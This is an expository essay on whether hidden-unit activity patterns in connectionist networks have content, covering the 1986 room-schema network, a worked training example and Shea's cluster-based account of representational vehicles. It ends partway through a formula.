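# Attributing content to connectionist networks: what hidden-unit activity patterns represent

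## What it means to say that a network state has content

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that models mental abilities with artificial neural networks. These networks consist of many simple units, loosely analogous to neurons, that pass activity to one another through connections of different strengths. Researchers commonly say that a pattern of activity in a network represents something, such as a vowel, a kitchen or, in a present-day language model, the truth of a sentence. People also use the word "represents" for thoughts. A person's belief that the kettle is on, for example, is about something and can be right or wrong. It is an open question whether "represents" means the same thing in both cases.

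### A network with three layers

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains how a unit's activation is calculated. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in the first unit excites the second and negative if it suppresses it. One unit's influence on another equals its activation times the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences, and an activation function turns the sum into that unit's own activation. The simplest activation function is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, a unit's activation is 1 if its sum exceeds 0.65 and 0 if it falls short.

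Suppose a tiny network sorts rooms. Its three input units stand for an oven, a sink and a bathtub, and someone sets each to 1 if the room has that item and 0 if it doesn't. Its two output units stand for "kitchen" and "bathroom". Two hidden units, A and B, lie between the inputs and outputs, and neither receive input from outside the network nor produce its output. The weights into A are 0.6 from the oven unit, 0.3 from the sink unit and −0.5 from the bathtub unit. The corresponding weights into B are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. A excites only the kitchen output, and B only the bathroom output.

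| Room | Sum at A | Sum at B | Hidden pattern (A, B) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with oven and sink | 0.9 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | kitchen |
| Bathroom with sink and bathtub | −0.2 | 1.0 | (0, 1) | bathroom |
| Kitchen with oven, sink and bathtub | 0.4 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | bathroom |

The list of activations across a group of units at one moment is an activity pattern. With two hidden units, each pattern is a point on a plane; with fifty, it is a point in a space of fifty dimensions. (This room sorter is a teaching example. The well-known room network of 1986 fills in what a room is likely to contain, has no hidden units, and runs on weights that its makers calculated without any training.)

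Nobody wants to set thousands of weights by hand, so modellers let errors do it. Training starts from random weights and a stock of examples with the right answers attached. The training program puts an example on the input units, lets activity run through to the output, compares the result with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a weight running into an output unit, the basic recipe (the delta rule) is

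change of weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit.

If the kitchen output should be at 1 but reaches only 0.4 while hidden unit A is at 1, then a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight from A by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. The weights into A and B are harder to correct because hidden units have no target activations. Backpropagation, the method behind the revival of connectionism in the 1980s, estimates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and adjusts the weights into it accordingly. It needs a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of a hard threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes some difference to the output. Training hidden units is worth the extra work because a network with a hidden layer can compute "one or the other but not both", which is impossible for a network whose inputs connect directly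 to its outputs, whatever its weights.

The modeller decides what a network's inputs and outputs stand for, but not what its hidden units stand for. Yet hidden activity often looks meaningful after training. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, turns English text into codes for speech sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, vowels and consonants came to produce two different characteristic patterns across all of its hidden units, though no single unit was a vowel unit or a consonant unit. The training targets were individual speech sounds, not the division into vowels and consonants. One could reasonably conclude that the network represents that division, but the conclusion needs an account of what representing is.

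### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan starts from a distinction that nearly everyone in this field accepts, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content. The content is how that state represents things as being, and it brings with it a condition under which the state is accurate. The two have different properties. The printed word "bathtub" has seven letters, for example, but the bathtubs it represents do not. In the room sorter, the hidden pattern (0, 1) would be a vehicle, and its content, if it has one, might be that the room is a bathroom. Only the vehicle has a causal role, since the activations and weights determine the output regardless of what the pattern represents, or whether it represents anything.

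The third room in the table shows why content requires the possibility of error. Some old city flats have a bathtub in the kitchen. The room sorter outputs "bathroom" for such a room, which is a mistake by the standard its makers chose when they labelled the output units. The hidden pattern is the same one that an ordinary bathroom produces, and whether it is also mistaken depends on what it means. If it means *this is a bathroom*, it is false. If it means *there is a bathtub here*, it is true, and the mistake occurs later, in the step from bathtub to bathroom. If it means *this is either a bathroom or a kitchen with a bathtub in it*, it is again true, and no room in the table could make it false.

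Correlation doesn't settle which of these readings is right, because the pattern correlates perfectly with both the second and the third across the three rooms. It also always allows a reading on which the state is never wrong, since we can take the state to mean whatever causes it. Egan links the two requirements, because a theory that doesn't give a state a determinate accuracy condition has no basis for saying that the state sometimes occurs when the condition fails. Her example is an internal state that cats normally cause and that a large rat causes on a dark night. To say that the rat was mistaken for a cat, we need a reason why the state means *cat* rather than *cat or large rat in the dark*.

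Not everyone uses the word "representation" this strictly. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) surveyed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They found that the most permissive usage, common in machine learning, counts any state that carries information about something as a representation of it. This usage is harmless for studying what information survives from one layer to the next. But it makes a person's heart rate a representation of their excitement, and Baker and colleagues point out that it provides no principle for identifying misrepresentation. They contrast it with stricter usages that also consider what the information is useful for, or what the system does with it. For example, an electrical outlet that looks like a face may trigger the brain's response to faces. This response is an error if we suppose that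 its job is to help pick out other people, but not if we consider it purely as a correlate, since it then tracks faces-or-outlets.

### What thoughts have that correlations lack

People ascribe beliefs with "that" clauses. "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown" relates Jill to the proposition expressed by "Jack broke his crown", and the verb specifies her attitude to it. She might instead hope or fear that he did. Philosophers therefore call these states propositional attitudes. The "that" clause gives the content of the attitude. Putting the content into words introduces standards, three of which matter for networks, though none is an agreed definition of thinking.

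Inference has seemed to mark off thought because the content of a thinker's state helps to explain what the state leads to. For example, a woman sees a wet street under a clear sky and concludes that the street sweeper has been past. Her belief that the street is wet leads her to that conclusion because of what the belief represents. If she also believed that a pipe had burst next door, the same belief about the street would lead her to a different conclusion. A barometer correlates with rain but doesn't infer anything. Mere association isn't inference either. "Salt" brings "pepper" to mind because the two have occurred together, and nothing about salt supports a conclusion about pepper. On the associationist view of the mind, as *Associationist Theories of Thought* by Eric Mandelbaum puts it in a passage that *Hume's Externalist Gambit* quotes, pairs of thoughts become linked through the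 organism's past experience. The worry about networks is that training sets their weights according to which things occur together, so every step inside them might be association rather than inference.

Inference also requires context-invariance, meaning that a state keeps its content and its inferential effects whatever else is active. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six can use that belief when she is out of milk and again when she is out of stamps. If it became a belief about some other shop whenever stamps came up, her reasoning about stamps would rest on an equivocation. A mere correlate may not be context-invariant, since a knock at the door usually goes with the postman at noon and with something else at midnight. Scientists who never mention belief value a related property. Baker and colleagues describe an internal state with the content "there is a cat" as more usable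 if it encodes the cat regardless of viewing angle, or of whether the cat is seen or heard, because later processes can then use the state without first filtering out those circumstances.

A person who can understand "the cup is left of the plate" can also understand "the plate is left of the cup" without being taught it separately. This is an example of systematicity, which means that whoever can think or infer one thing can also think or infer others of related structure. In the case of inference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can conclude P from "P and (Q and R)" but not from "P and Q". A tourist who has memorised one sentence from a phrasebook lacks this ability, which suggests that he doesn't grasp the parts of the sentence and how they fit together. Correlations need not be systematic. A detector that lights up when the cup is left of the plate may have no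 counterpart for the reverse arrangement and still work just as well.

Opacity, unlike the others, concerns the ascription of a content at least as much as the state itself. (It has nothing to do with a model being hard to understand.) Suppose a man believes that his upstairs neighbour plays the piano badly, and doesn't know that the neighbour is also his dentist. It is true that he believes his neighbour plays badly, but it seems false that he believes his dentist does, though both descriptions pick out the same person. Gottlob Frege, the logician who raised the puzzle in 1892, held that a belief report has to capture how the believer represents the thing, as well as which thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out his solution and several rivals. Correlation is the same under either description. If a doorbell's ringing correlates with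 the neighbour's arrival, it also correlates with the dentist's, because there is only one arrival. So if a network state represents a thing in one way and not in another, something besides the correlation has to make that so.

### Symbols, networks and two questions

The obvious model of a system that meets these standards is a digital computer working on sentences. In such a classical system, a representation is a string of symbols, and rules respond to the string's form. Given "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", a rule that applies to any sentence of the form "p and q" writes out "Fred likes broccoli". The rule responds only to form, but the conclusion follows from the premise because the form reflects how the content is put together. This is the classical explanation of how a state can lead to another because of what it represents, even if only the vehicle's form has causal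 effects. A connectionist network has no evident counterpart to the rule. It stores what it has learned in its weights, and it processes information as one pattern of activity produces the next. No part of a pattern need stand for Fred. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known attack on connectionism, takes both sides to be committed to representational states, and argues from systematicity that these states must be structured. Both sides also agree that a network can implement a classical system, so a network diagram doesn't settle which kind of system it depicts.

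The first question about hidden activity patterns is whether they represent anything at all, in a sense that leaves room for mistakes. The second is whether they represent in the way thoughts do, so that they mediate inferences, belong to a systematic family and support opaque ascriptions. The second question arises only if the answer to the first is yes, and that answer doesn't settle it. It is easy to assume that it does, because "the network represents that the room is a kitchen" has the grammar of a belief report.

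Nicholas Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops a theory on which the hidden layers of trained networks have states with content, and he argues that those contents help to explain how a network gets new cases right. He says that the theory doesn't account for conceptual representation or for anything like Frege's ways of representing a thing, and that it gives no reason to think such networks are fully compositional, meaning that they build complex contents out of reusable parts. Martin Davies, in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, starts from the ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences. He argues that this view favours a language of thought (sentence-like representations in the head), and he finds a prima facie tension between that ordinary view and the connectionist programme. Whether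 a network has concepts, Fregean ways of representing things or compositional structure would matter much less on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which counts a system as a believer if treating it as one predicts well what it will do.

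## The network that fills in the contents of rooms

The room network takes a little information about a room, such as that it has an oven, and fills in the rest of a typical kitchen. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues used it in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986) to argue for a new view of schemata. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for their kind of connectionism.) In the psychology of the time, a schema was a stored structure of general knowledge about a kind of thing, such as a kitchen or a visit to a restaurant. It had slots, each with a default value that applied unless another was specified. These defaults explained why someone who hears about a kitchen assumes it has a sink.

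In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky's frames and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's scripts turned this idea into explicit data structures. Rumelhart and colleagues found these too rigid, because the default for one slot should depend on what fills the others. A large bedroom is more likely to have a fireplace than a small one, so filling the size slot should change the default for the fireplace. Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony had made this point in 1977, but by 1986 no implementation had captured it. The room network captures this dependence without using slots.

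### Eighty descriptions

The data came from two people. They imagined an office and said whether each of 40 descriptors applied to it. They did the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, then for another office, and so on. This produced 16 descriptions of each of the five types of room, or 80 in all.

The descriptors cover parts of the room (ceiling, walls, door, windows), five sizes from very-small to very-large, and 31 things the room might contain, such as a typewriter or a toilet. Each descriptor has one unit. The authors call a feature like "has a television" a microfeature. No descriptor names a type of room, so there is no unit for "kitchen".

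Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a formal experiment. They wanted a reasonable set of data quickly, and they modified it slightly to bring out certain points. The runs therefore show what this kind of mechanism can do, but they are weak evidence about how people remember rooms.

The network has no hidden units. All 40 are visible, meaning that each can receive input from outside the network. The authors calculated the weights directly, though they remark that a network could in principle learn from the 80 descriptions by one of the learning rules they discuss elsewhere.

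### From counts to weights

The formula for the weight between units i and j is

wᵢⱼ = −ln [ P(xᵢ = 0 and xⱼ = 1) × P(xᵢ = 1 and xⱼ = 0) ÷ ( P(xᵢ = 1 and xⱼ = 1) × P(xᵢ = 0 and xⱼ = 0) ) ]

Here xᵢ is 1 if descriptor i applies in a description and 0 otherwise. P is the proportion of descriptions that show the combination in the brackets, and ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction covers the descriptions in which only one of the two descriptors applies, and the bottom covers those in which both or neither apply. Because of the minus sign, agreement between the descriptors makes the weight positive.

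The counts in this table are invented, but they add up to 80 descriptions in each row.

| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove, refrigerator | 15 | 1 | 1 | 63 | ln 945 ≈ 6.85 |
| oven, bed | 1 | 15 | 20 | 44 | ln 0.147 ≈ −1.92 |

For the first pair, the 80s cancel and the fraction is (1 × 1) ÷ (15 × 63), or 1/945. Minus the logarithm of 1/945 is the logarithm of 945. For the second pair, the fraction is (20 × 15) ÷ (1 × 44), or about 6.8, and minus its logarithm is −1.92.

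Among the invented rooms, the odds of a stove are 15 to 1 in those with a refrigerator and 1 to 63 in those without one. Finding a refrigerator therefore multiplies the odds of a stove by 945, and the weight between the two descriptors is the logarithm of that factor. A bed multiplies the odds of an oven by about 0.147, so the weight between them is negative. If two descriptors are independent, the factor is 1 and the weight is 0. The factor is the same whichever descriptor one starts from, so the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ).

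Each unit also has a bias, a constant input that reflects how common its descriptor is:

biasᵢ = −ln [ P(xᵢ = 0) ÷ P(xᵢ = 1) ]

In the invented counts, 16 of the 80 rooms have a stove, so the bias of the stove unit is −ln(64 ÷ 16), or about −1.39. A unit has a positive bias if its descriptor applies to more than half the rooms, and a bias of 0 if it applies to exactly half.

With only 80 descriptions, some combinations may never occur, and a zero in the formula makes the weight infinite or undefined. Every probability is therefore assumed to be at least 0.00001. When two items never occur together, the data determine the sign of the weight, but its size depends largely on this minimum. Suppose that 16 rooms have an oven, 16 others have a bathtub and none has both. The weight is about −8.8 with a minimum of 0.00001, but would be about −4.2 with a minimum of 0.001.

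### Settling

To run the network, someone clamps one or more units, which means holding their activations at 1, and lets the others change. A later handbook chapter, *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, sets out the procedure. The program picks a unit at random and works out its net input:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + inputᵢ + biasᵢ

The first term multiplies the activation aⱼ of every other unit by the weight between it and unit i, and adds up the results. The second term, inputᵢ, is any evidence from outside that falls short of a clamp. The program then changes the unit's activation:

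if netᵢ is above 0, aᵢ changes by netᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)

otherwise, aᵢ changes by netᵢ × aᵢ

Positive net input pushes a unit's activation towards 1 and negative net input pushes it towards 0, in steps that shrink as the activation nears that limit. The program then picks another unit.

Suppose a network has just two units, stove and refrigerator, with an invented weight of 6.85 between them and invented biases of −1.39. If the refrigerator unit is clamped at 1, the net input to the stove unit is 6.85 − 1.39 = 5.46, which would push its activation far past 1 in a single step. The handbook's program scales the net input down by a constant and cuts off any activation that would leave the range from 0 to 1. With a constant of 0.05, the stove unit's activation rises from 0 to 0.27 on the first update, to 0.47 on the second, and so on towards 1.

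In the full network, units switch on at different times and then affect one another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does uses a quantity called goodness of fit, G:

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ (once for each pair) + Σ inputᵢaᵢ + Σ biasᵢaᵢ

A pair of active units adds to G if the weight between them is positive and subtracts from it if the weight is negative. In the two-unit network, G is 0 when both units are off, −1.39 when only one is on, and 4.08 when both are on. When the refrigerator unit is on, turning on the stove unit therefore raises G from −1.39 to 4.08. This increase equals the stove unit's net input, allowing for rounding.

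In G, the terms containing aᵢ add up to aᵢ multiplied by netᵢ, so ∂G/∂aᵢ = netᵢ. Raising the activation of a unit with positive net input must therefore raise G, and so must lowering the activation of a unit with negative net input. The update rule makes only these two kinds of change, so G can't fall. It also can't rise forever, because activations stay between 0 and 1, so the network ends up in a state that further updates don't change. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that networks with symmetric weights behave this way if only one unit changes at a time. If units could change simultaneously, two units with a negative weight between them could both switch on, then both switch off, and keep alternating.

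Settling finds a peak of G, but not necessarily the highest one. In the two-unit network, if nothing is clamped and both units start at 0, each has a net input of −1.39 and stays off. G would be higher with both on, but turning on either one alone lowers it. The peak the network reaches therefore depends on its starting state, which the clamped units largely determine.

### What the network filled in

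In the runs they display, Rumelhart and colleagues kept "ceiling" on throughout to indicate that the subject was rooms, and they clamped one other descriptor.

| Clamped with "ceiling" | Room it settled on | Size it filled in |
|---|---|---|
| oven | kitchen | small |
| desk | office | large |
| bathtub | bathroom | very-small |
| sofa | living room | very-large |
| bed | bedroom | medium |

With "oven" clamped, the coffee-cup unit came on first, weakly. Sink and refrigerator followed, then "small", then toaster and coffeepot. The final state had 15 active units. Eight were for kitchen things (oven, stove, refrigerator, sink, cupboard, toaster, coffeepot and coffee-cup), and the other seven represented a small room with walls, a ceiling, a window, drapes, a clock and a telephone. The result is a recognisable kitchen, although it has no door. An online teaching version from Virtual Labs' *Parallel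 and distributed processing* also reaches a kitchen from "oven" and "ceiling", after 17 update cycles.

Forty units that can each be on or off have 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, the network always settled into one of five when they clamped exactly one descriptor. Comparing five with a trillion overstates the result a little, since the researchers had asked about five kinds of room. Still, the formula for the weights doesn't use the kind of room each description was of. It uses only which pairs of descriptors occurred together, and the five types emerge from that.

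The paper also plots flat slices of the landscape of G, each passing through three of the peaks. A fairly high ridge connects the bedroom and office peaks, so a mixture of the two violates few constraints. Bedroom, office and living room sit on a sort of plateau. In the slice through bedroom, kitchen and bathroom, G drops well below zero between the peaks. The slices also show how clamping a unit steers the network. With "bed" clamped on, a dip separates the starting state from the kitchen peak, and the network can't cross it because it only moves uphill. With nothing clamped, the network can climb to either peak.

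When "bed" and "sofa", two descriptors that belong to different rooms, were both clamped on, the network settled into what the authors call a large, fancy bedroom, with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The default bedroom is medium-sized and the default living room is very large, so the sofa changed the bedroom's size. The authors add that a bedroom set to "large" also acquires a fireplace. The network therefore has the dependence between defaults that Rumelhart and Ortony had asked for, without anyone writing a rule about fireplaces in large bedrooms. The result is partly due to the clamps, which rule out every state in which either piece of furniture is missing. The network then finds the best of the remaining states.

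Smaller groups of units show the same behaviour as whole rooms. The default office has no window. If one varies only its window and drapes units, G is highest with both off, slightly lower with both on, and low with one on and the other off. So once either unit is on, turning on the other raises G. The stove and refrigerator in the two-unit example also have two peaks with a dip between them, but there the higher peak is with both on. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the window and its drapes as a subschema, a small schema that can occur as a whole in several kinds of room. Desk and desk-chair form another, as do easy chair and floor lamp.

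### A schema that nobody stored

*Schemata and Sequential Thought* draws its main conclusion from these runs: "There is no representational object which is a schema." In a frame system, the kitchen frame stays in memory, and the program fetches it when needed. The room network stores only weights. The kitchen pattern exists only while the units are in that state, though the weights can produce it again from a suitable starting point.

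The paper describes several advantages of this approach. A programmer who writes a kitchen frame must decide which features belong to it, which of them are fixed and which can vary, and whether kitchens need a frame at all. In the network, these are all matters of degree. A descriptor belongs to the kitchen to the extent that its weights tie it to the other kitchen descriptors. A loosely tied group forms a broad, rounded hill in the landscape, from which the network moves easily to another state. Learning would also be simpler, because the system would never have to create a new schema explicitly. The weights would change a little with each example until the network began to behave as if it had one.

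One could argue that the network does store a kitchen schema, spread across its weights. The weights among oven, stove, sink and toaster make the kitchen pattern stable, and they exist even when the network isn't running. "Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models" comes close to agreeing, since it says that tightly connected groups of units correspond best to the traditional schema. But it denies that the schema is a separate item. In a conventional program, deleting the kitchen frame leaves the office frame unchanged. In the room network, some weights matter mostly to kitchens, but others that support the kitchen pattern, such as the one between telephone and clock, also affect which states are stable for other rooms.

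The weights explain why the network goes from one state to another, while the activity pattern is its current state. The pattern is therefore the natural candidate for a vehicle that carries the content *this room is a kitchen*. In the 1986 network this candidate is less interesting than it looks, because each unit stands for its descriptor only by the designers' assignment. The settled pattern stands for a list of 15 such descriptors, and "kitchen" is a reader's name for the list. No further part of the network takes the pattern as input and responds to it as a kitchen. Finding a state whose content nobody assigned requires a network with hidden units.

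### Where pairs run out

The authors say that hidden units would not change the basic behaviour they wanted to illustrate, but that in general a network would need them to give the different coalitions of units enough coherence. They warn against mistaking any hidden unit for a schema.

A small invented case shows what pairwise weights miss. Suppose that someone collects 80 bedsits and living rooms in which a television goes with a bed or a sofa but never with both:

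| Bed | Sofa | Television | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 |
| no | yes | yes | 20 |
| yes | no | yes | 20 |
| yes | yes | no | 20 |

Together, the presence or absence of a bed and of a sofa determines whether a room has a television. But half of the rooms with a bed have a television, and so do half of the rooms without a bed. The weight between bed and television is therefore ln 1 = 0, and the other two weights and all three biases are also 0. As a result, the television unit always has a net input of 0, and its activation never changes, whichever units are clamped. The formula misses the regularity because it uses only two descriptors at a time, while the regularity involves all three. Adding a hidden unit that turns on when bed and sofa are both present would let the network capture it.

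Real rooms are rarely this awkward. But pairwise weights also add up the evidence from active descriptors as though each were independent. In a kitchen, the stove, the refrigerator and the toaster all raise the net input of the sink unit, even though they largely indicate the same thing. A layer of hidden units allows a network to combine such evidence first and pass on a result that later units can share.

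### A version that learns

A trained version of the room network would use the same 80 descriptions. The design below is an illustration, not a published model. It has 40 input units, six hidden units and 40 output units, with one input and one output for each descriptor. Activity passes only from the inputs through the hidden units to the outputs, so the network does not settle into a state over repeated updates.

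The network's task is to complete a room description with gaps in it. The training program takes a room, such as one of the 16 kitchens, and hides a random part of its description. An input unit is set to 1 if its descriptor applies, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if the program has hidden it. The targets for the output units are the complete description, and neither the input nor the targets include the word "kitchen".

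The gaps in the inputs prevent the network from solving the task by copying. If the inputs were always complete and there were 40 hidden units, the network could copy each descriptor straight to the output and would learn nothing about rooms. When the sink descriptor is missing from the input, the network has to compute the output for the sink from the remaining descriptors.

The hidden and output units use the S-shaped activation function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−net)), where net is a unit's net input. The program then measures the error. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, mention two common measures, the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets and a logarithmic one called cross-entropy. With cross-entropy the arithmetic is simpler, because the error signal for each output unit is just its target minus its activation. Backpropagation then gives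 each hidden unit an error signal of its own:

hidden error signal = a × (1 − a) × Σ (weight to an output unit × that unit's error signal)

where a is the activation of the hidden unit. The weights then change by the delta rule, with the receiving unit's error signal in place of the difference between desired and actual activation.

Here is one step with invented numbers. The input includes an oven, and the program has withheld the values for the sink and the bed. One hidden unit is at 0.8, with a weight of 2 to the sink output and −1 to the bed output. The sink output is at 0.3 and should be 1, so its error signal is 0.7. The bed output is at 0.4 and should be 0, so its error signal is −0.4. If the other outputs are already right, the error signal for the hidden unit is 0.8 × 0.2 × (2 × 0.7 + (−1) × (−0.4)), or 0.288. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from the oven input to this hidden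 unit rises by about 0.029.

The oven unit now excites, slightly more strongly, a hidden unit that turns the sink unit on and the bed unit off. The same thing happens to the refrigerator unit on another round, for the same reason. After thousands of such steps, inputs with similar correct completions will tend to excite the same hidden units, even if they share no descriptors.

The output units receive information from the inputs only through the hidden layer. The network can therefore use information in the visible part of a description to predict the missing part only if that information affects the hidden layer's activity pattern. In these data the type of room is the most useful thing to encode, since it helps to predict nearly every descriptor. But a network that encoded only the type would make the same prediction about a fireplace for every bedroom. To do as well as the 1986 network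 did with the bed and the sofa, a network must also encode something about size or grandeur. It also needs a way to keep windows and drapes together in the rooms that have them.

The network can tell types of room apart without having one hidden unit for each type. Three on-off units have eight possible patterns, enough to distinguish five types, and six graded units have far more. If the network were trained twice from different random weights, its hidden units could play different roles each time and still fill in the gaps equally well.

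### Networks that people did train

The most similar model with published results is another by Rumelhart, which Rogers and McClelland (2003) take as their starting point in *Semantic Cognition*. Its development parallels the step from the calculated room network to a trained one. In 1981 Geoffrey Hinton, who also worked on the room network, described a network that inferred an item's properties from its similarity to other items. He had to design the internal patterns himself, because no method existed for discovering good ones until backpropagation in the mid-1980s. Rumelhart then simplified Hinton's design and trained a network to do what an older model by Ross Quillian had done with a hierarchy of stored propositions. During training, the network's internal patterns for different concepts became more distinct in stages, much as Frank Keil had observed in the development of children's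 concepts.

Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network provides a cleaner test of what training contributes. It read simple sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* reports that verbs produced similar patterns in the hidden layer, that these differed from the patterns for nouns, and that the patterns for animate nouns grouped together. Elman had given every word an arbitrary input pattern, so the inputs for "dog" and "cat" were no more alike than those for any other two words. The grouping could only have come from how the words were used in the sentences.

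MIT News described a network that researchers had trained to sort images by type of scene, such as a kitchen or a conference room. Its lower layers responded to geometric patterns, and its higher layers appeared to pick out particular classes of objects, although that was not the task. The 1986 room network works in the opposite direction, starting from objects and ending up with kinds of room.

A trained room network would be easier to misjudge than Elman's. Two complete descriptions of kitchens share most of their descriptors, so they would produce fairly similar hidden patterns even with the random weights the network has before training. A cluster of kitchen patterns in the hidden layer would therefore be little evidence of what the network had learned. A better test would be to present "oven" alone, and then "refrigerator" and "toaster" together. These two inputs share no descriptors,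 so random weights would give them unrelated patterns. If their patterns were close together after training but not before, the network would have learned the connection from the 80 descriptions.

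## Which internal states carry the content

If training brings the hidden pattern for "oven" close to the pattern for "refrigerator" with "toaster", then something in the hidden layer groups kitchens. It could be a single unit that comes on for kitchens, the exact pattern across all six hidden units, the region where such patterns gather, or a line through activation space along which rooms become more kitchen-like. These are different proposals about the vehicle, and they lead to different contents.

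### One unit, one feature

Modellers label each output unit with one property, so one might assume that each hidden unit also represents one property. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption. On this view, a hidden unit represents whatever the inputs that activate it most have in common, and a pattern across the whole layer represents a mixture of its units' properties, in proportion to their activations.

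This reading suits the 1986 room network, whose units were assigned descriptors. But a hidden unit in the trained network might respond strongly to kitchens, to offices with a coffeepot and to bathrooms with a cupboard, and its content would have to be that whole disjunction. Shea objects that such contents look nothing like the ones we ascribe to people. They are also fragile, because adding a seventh hidden unit, or revising what one unit stands for, changes the content of every pattern in the layer. Two networks trained on the same rooms would rarely share any contents, since they usually have hidden units that respond to different things.

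I find his objection about untrained networks the most convincing of these, because it doesn't depend on how odd the contents look.

 

Even with random weights, every hidden unit responds more to some rooms than to others, so we can always assign it some contrived property. The microfeatural reading therefore assigns content even to a network that has learned nothing. A hidden unit may still respond cleanly to kitchens, but a modeller has to find such a unit rather than assume there is one.

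### Four requirements on a vehicle

Shea approaches vehicles through a sceptic's challenge. The sceptic grants that networks perform well but puts it down to brute association, with nothing further to explain. A full list of the weights would predict every output, but the list differs from one trained network to the next, so it can't show what successful networks have in common. Shea argues that a useful vehicle should:

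1. abstract away from particular activity patterns and weights;
2. capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it does its task;
3. be something that other networks trained on the same task can share;
4. help to explain how the network gets new samples right.

He deliberately doesn't require vehicles to combine as words do in a sentence, since that would decide the case against networks in advance.

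Whole patterns of hidden-unit activity explain how the network produces its output, because they are the only input the output units receive. But two kitchens hardly ever produce exactly the same pattern, and a network with ten hidden units can't produce any of the patterns of a network with six. If patterns can only be identical or different, the pattern for a new kitchen has nothing in common with the patterns for earlier ones.

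Shea proposes that clusters of hidden-unit activity patterns carry the content. To find the clusters, one freezes the weights after training, presents the training samples again and records the hidden pattern for each sample that the network handles correctly. Patterns that lie close to one another and far from the rest form a cluster. Closeness matters because similar patterns, passed through the same weights, tend to produce similar activity in the next layer. Distant patterns can also lead to the same output, but only if the weights happen to map them to it.

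Two patterns that are close together can still produce different outputs, because a small difference between them can have a big effect where the weights are large. Shea therefore suggests that we could redraw the clusters according to how much a small shift changes the next layer's response, but he leaves open whether this would work in practice.

### A kitchen the network has never seen

For example, a kitchen in a converted school might have an oven, a sink and a toaster, but also a sofa, a combination that no room in the training set has. The input omits the refrigerator. The table gives invented activations for the six hidden units, along with the average patterns for the training kitchens and bathrooms. The weights from the hidden units to the refrigerator output are 3, −2, 1, −2, 2 and −3, with no bias.

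| Room | Hidden pattern | Distance from average kitchen | Refrigerator output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average kitchen | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| School kitchen | (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Average bathroom | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.41 | 0.03 |

Shea's explanation of why the network correctly fills in a refrigerator has two parts. First, the new pattern falls in the region that the training kitchens occupy, so the network treats this room as it treated them. Second, this treatment gives the right answer because the room is also a kitchen, and being a kitchen bears on whether a room has a refrigerator. The explanation thus mentions a property of the room as well as a state of the network, and Shea takes the cluster to represent that property.

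He limits this explanation to networks that get some new samples right, where those samples fall into existing clusters because they share a task-relevant property with the training samples. If a new room falls into the kitchen cluster by luck, the explanation fails.

The account also allows for misrepresentation. A utility room with a sink, cupboards and a refrigerator might produce a pattern in the kitchen cluster, and the network would fill in an oven. The hidden layer would then have misrepresented the room as a kitchen. Shea uses an often-told, unpublished story about a network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks but failed on a new batch. In the first batch, all the pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light.

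The room network raises a problem for the stronger version of the proposal, in which all the patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle. A bedroom's position within its cluster has to matter, because a large bedroom should get a fireplace and a medium one shouldn't. Shea accepts that such cases need a finer level of vehicles below the cluster. In his more modest version, the centres of the clusters are the basic vehicles and other patterns are combinations of them. There may also be no clean gaps between clusters. In the 1986 network, the bedroom, the office and the living room sat on a plateau, and in a trained network their clusters could easily merge.

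### Regions drawn by the output units

*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes a proposal by Azhar (2016) that avoids vague boundaries. Azhar's vehicles of content are polytopes, regions of activation space with flat sides. The weights into the output units determine where these sides lie. In the room network, the refrigerator output exceeds 0.5 when its net input is above 0, and the points where the net input is exactly 0 form a flat boundary. This boundary separates the patterns that lead to "refrigerator" from those that lead to "no refrigerator".

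To give a region its content, Azhar calculates how strongly it is associated with each class of input:

P(class and region) × log₂ [ P(class and region) ÷ ( P(class) × P(region) ) ]

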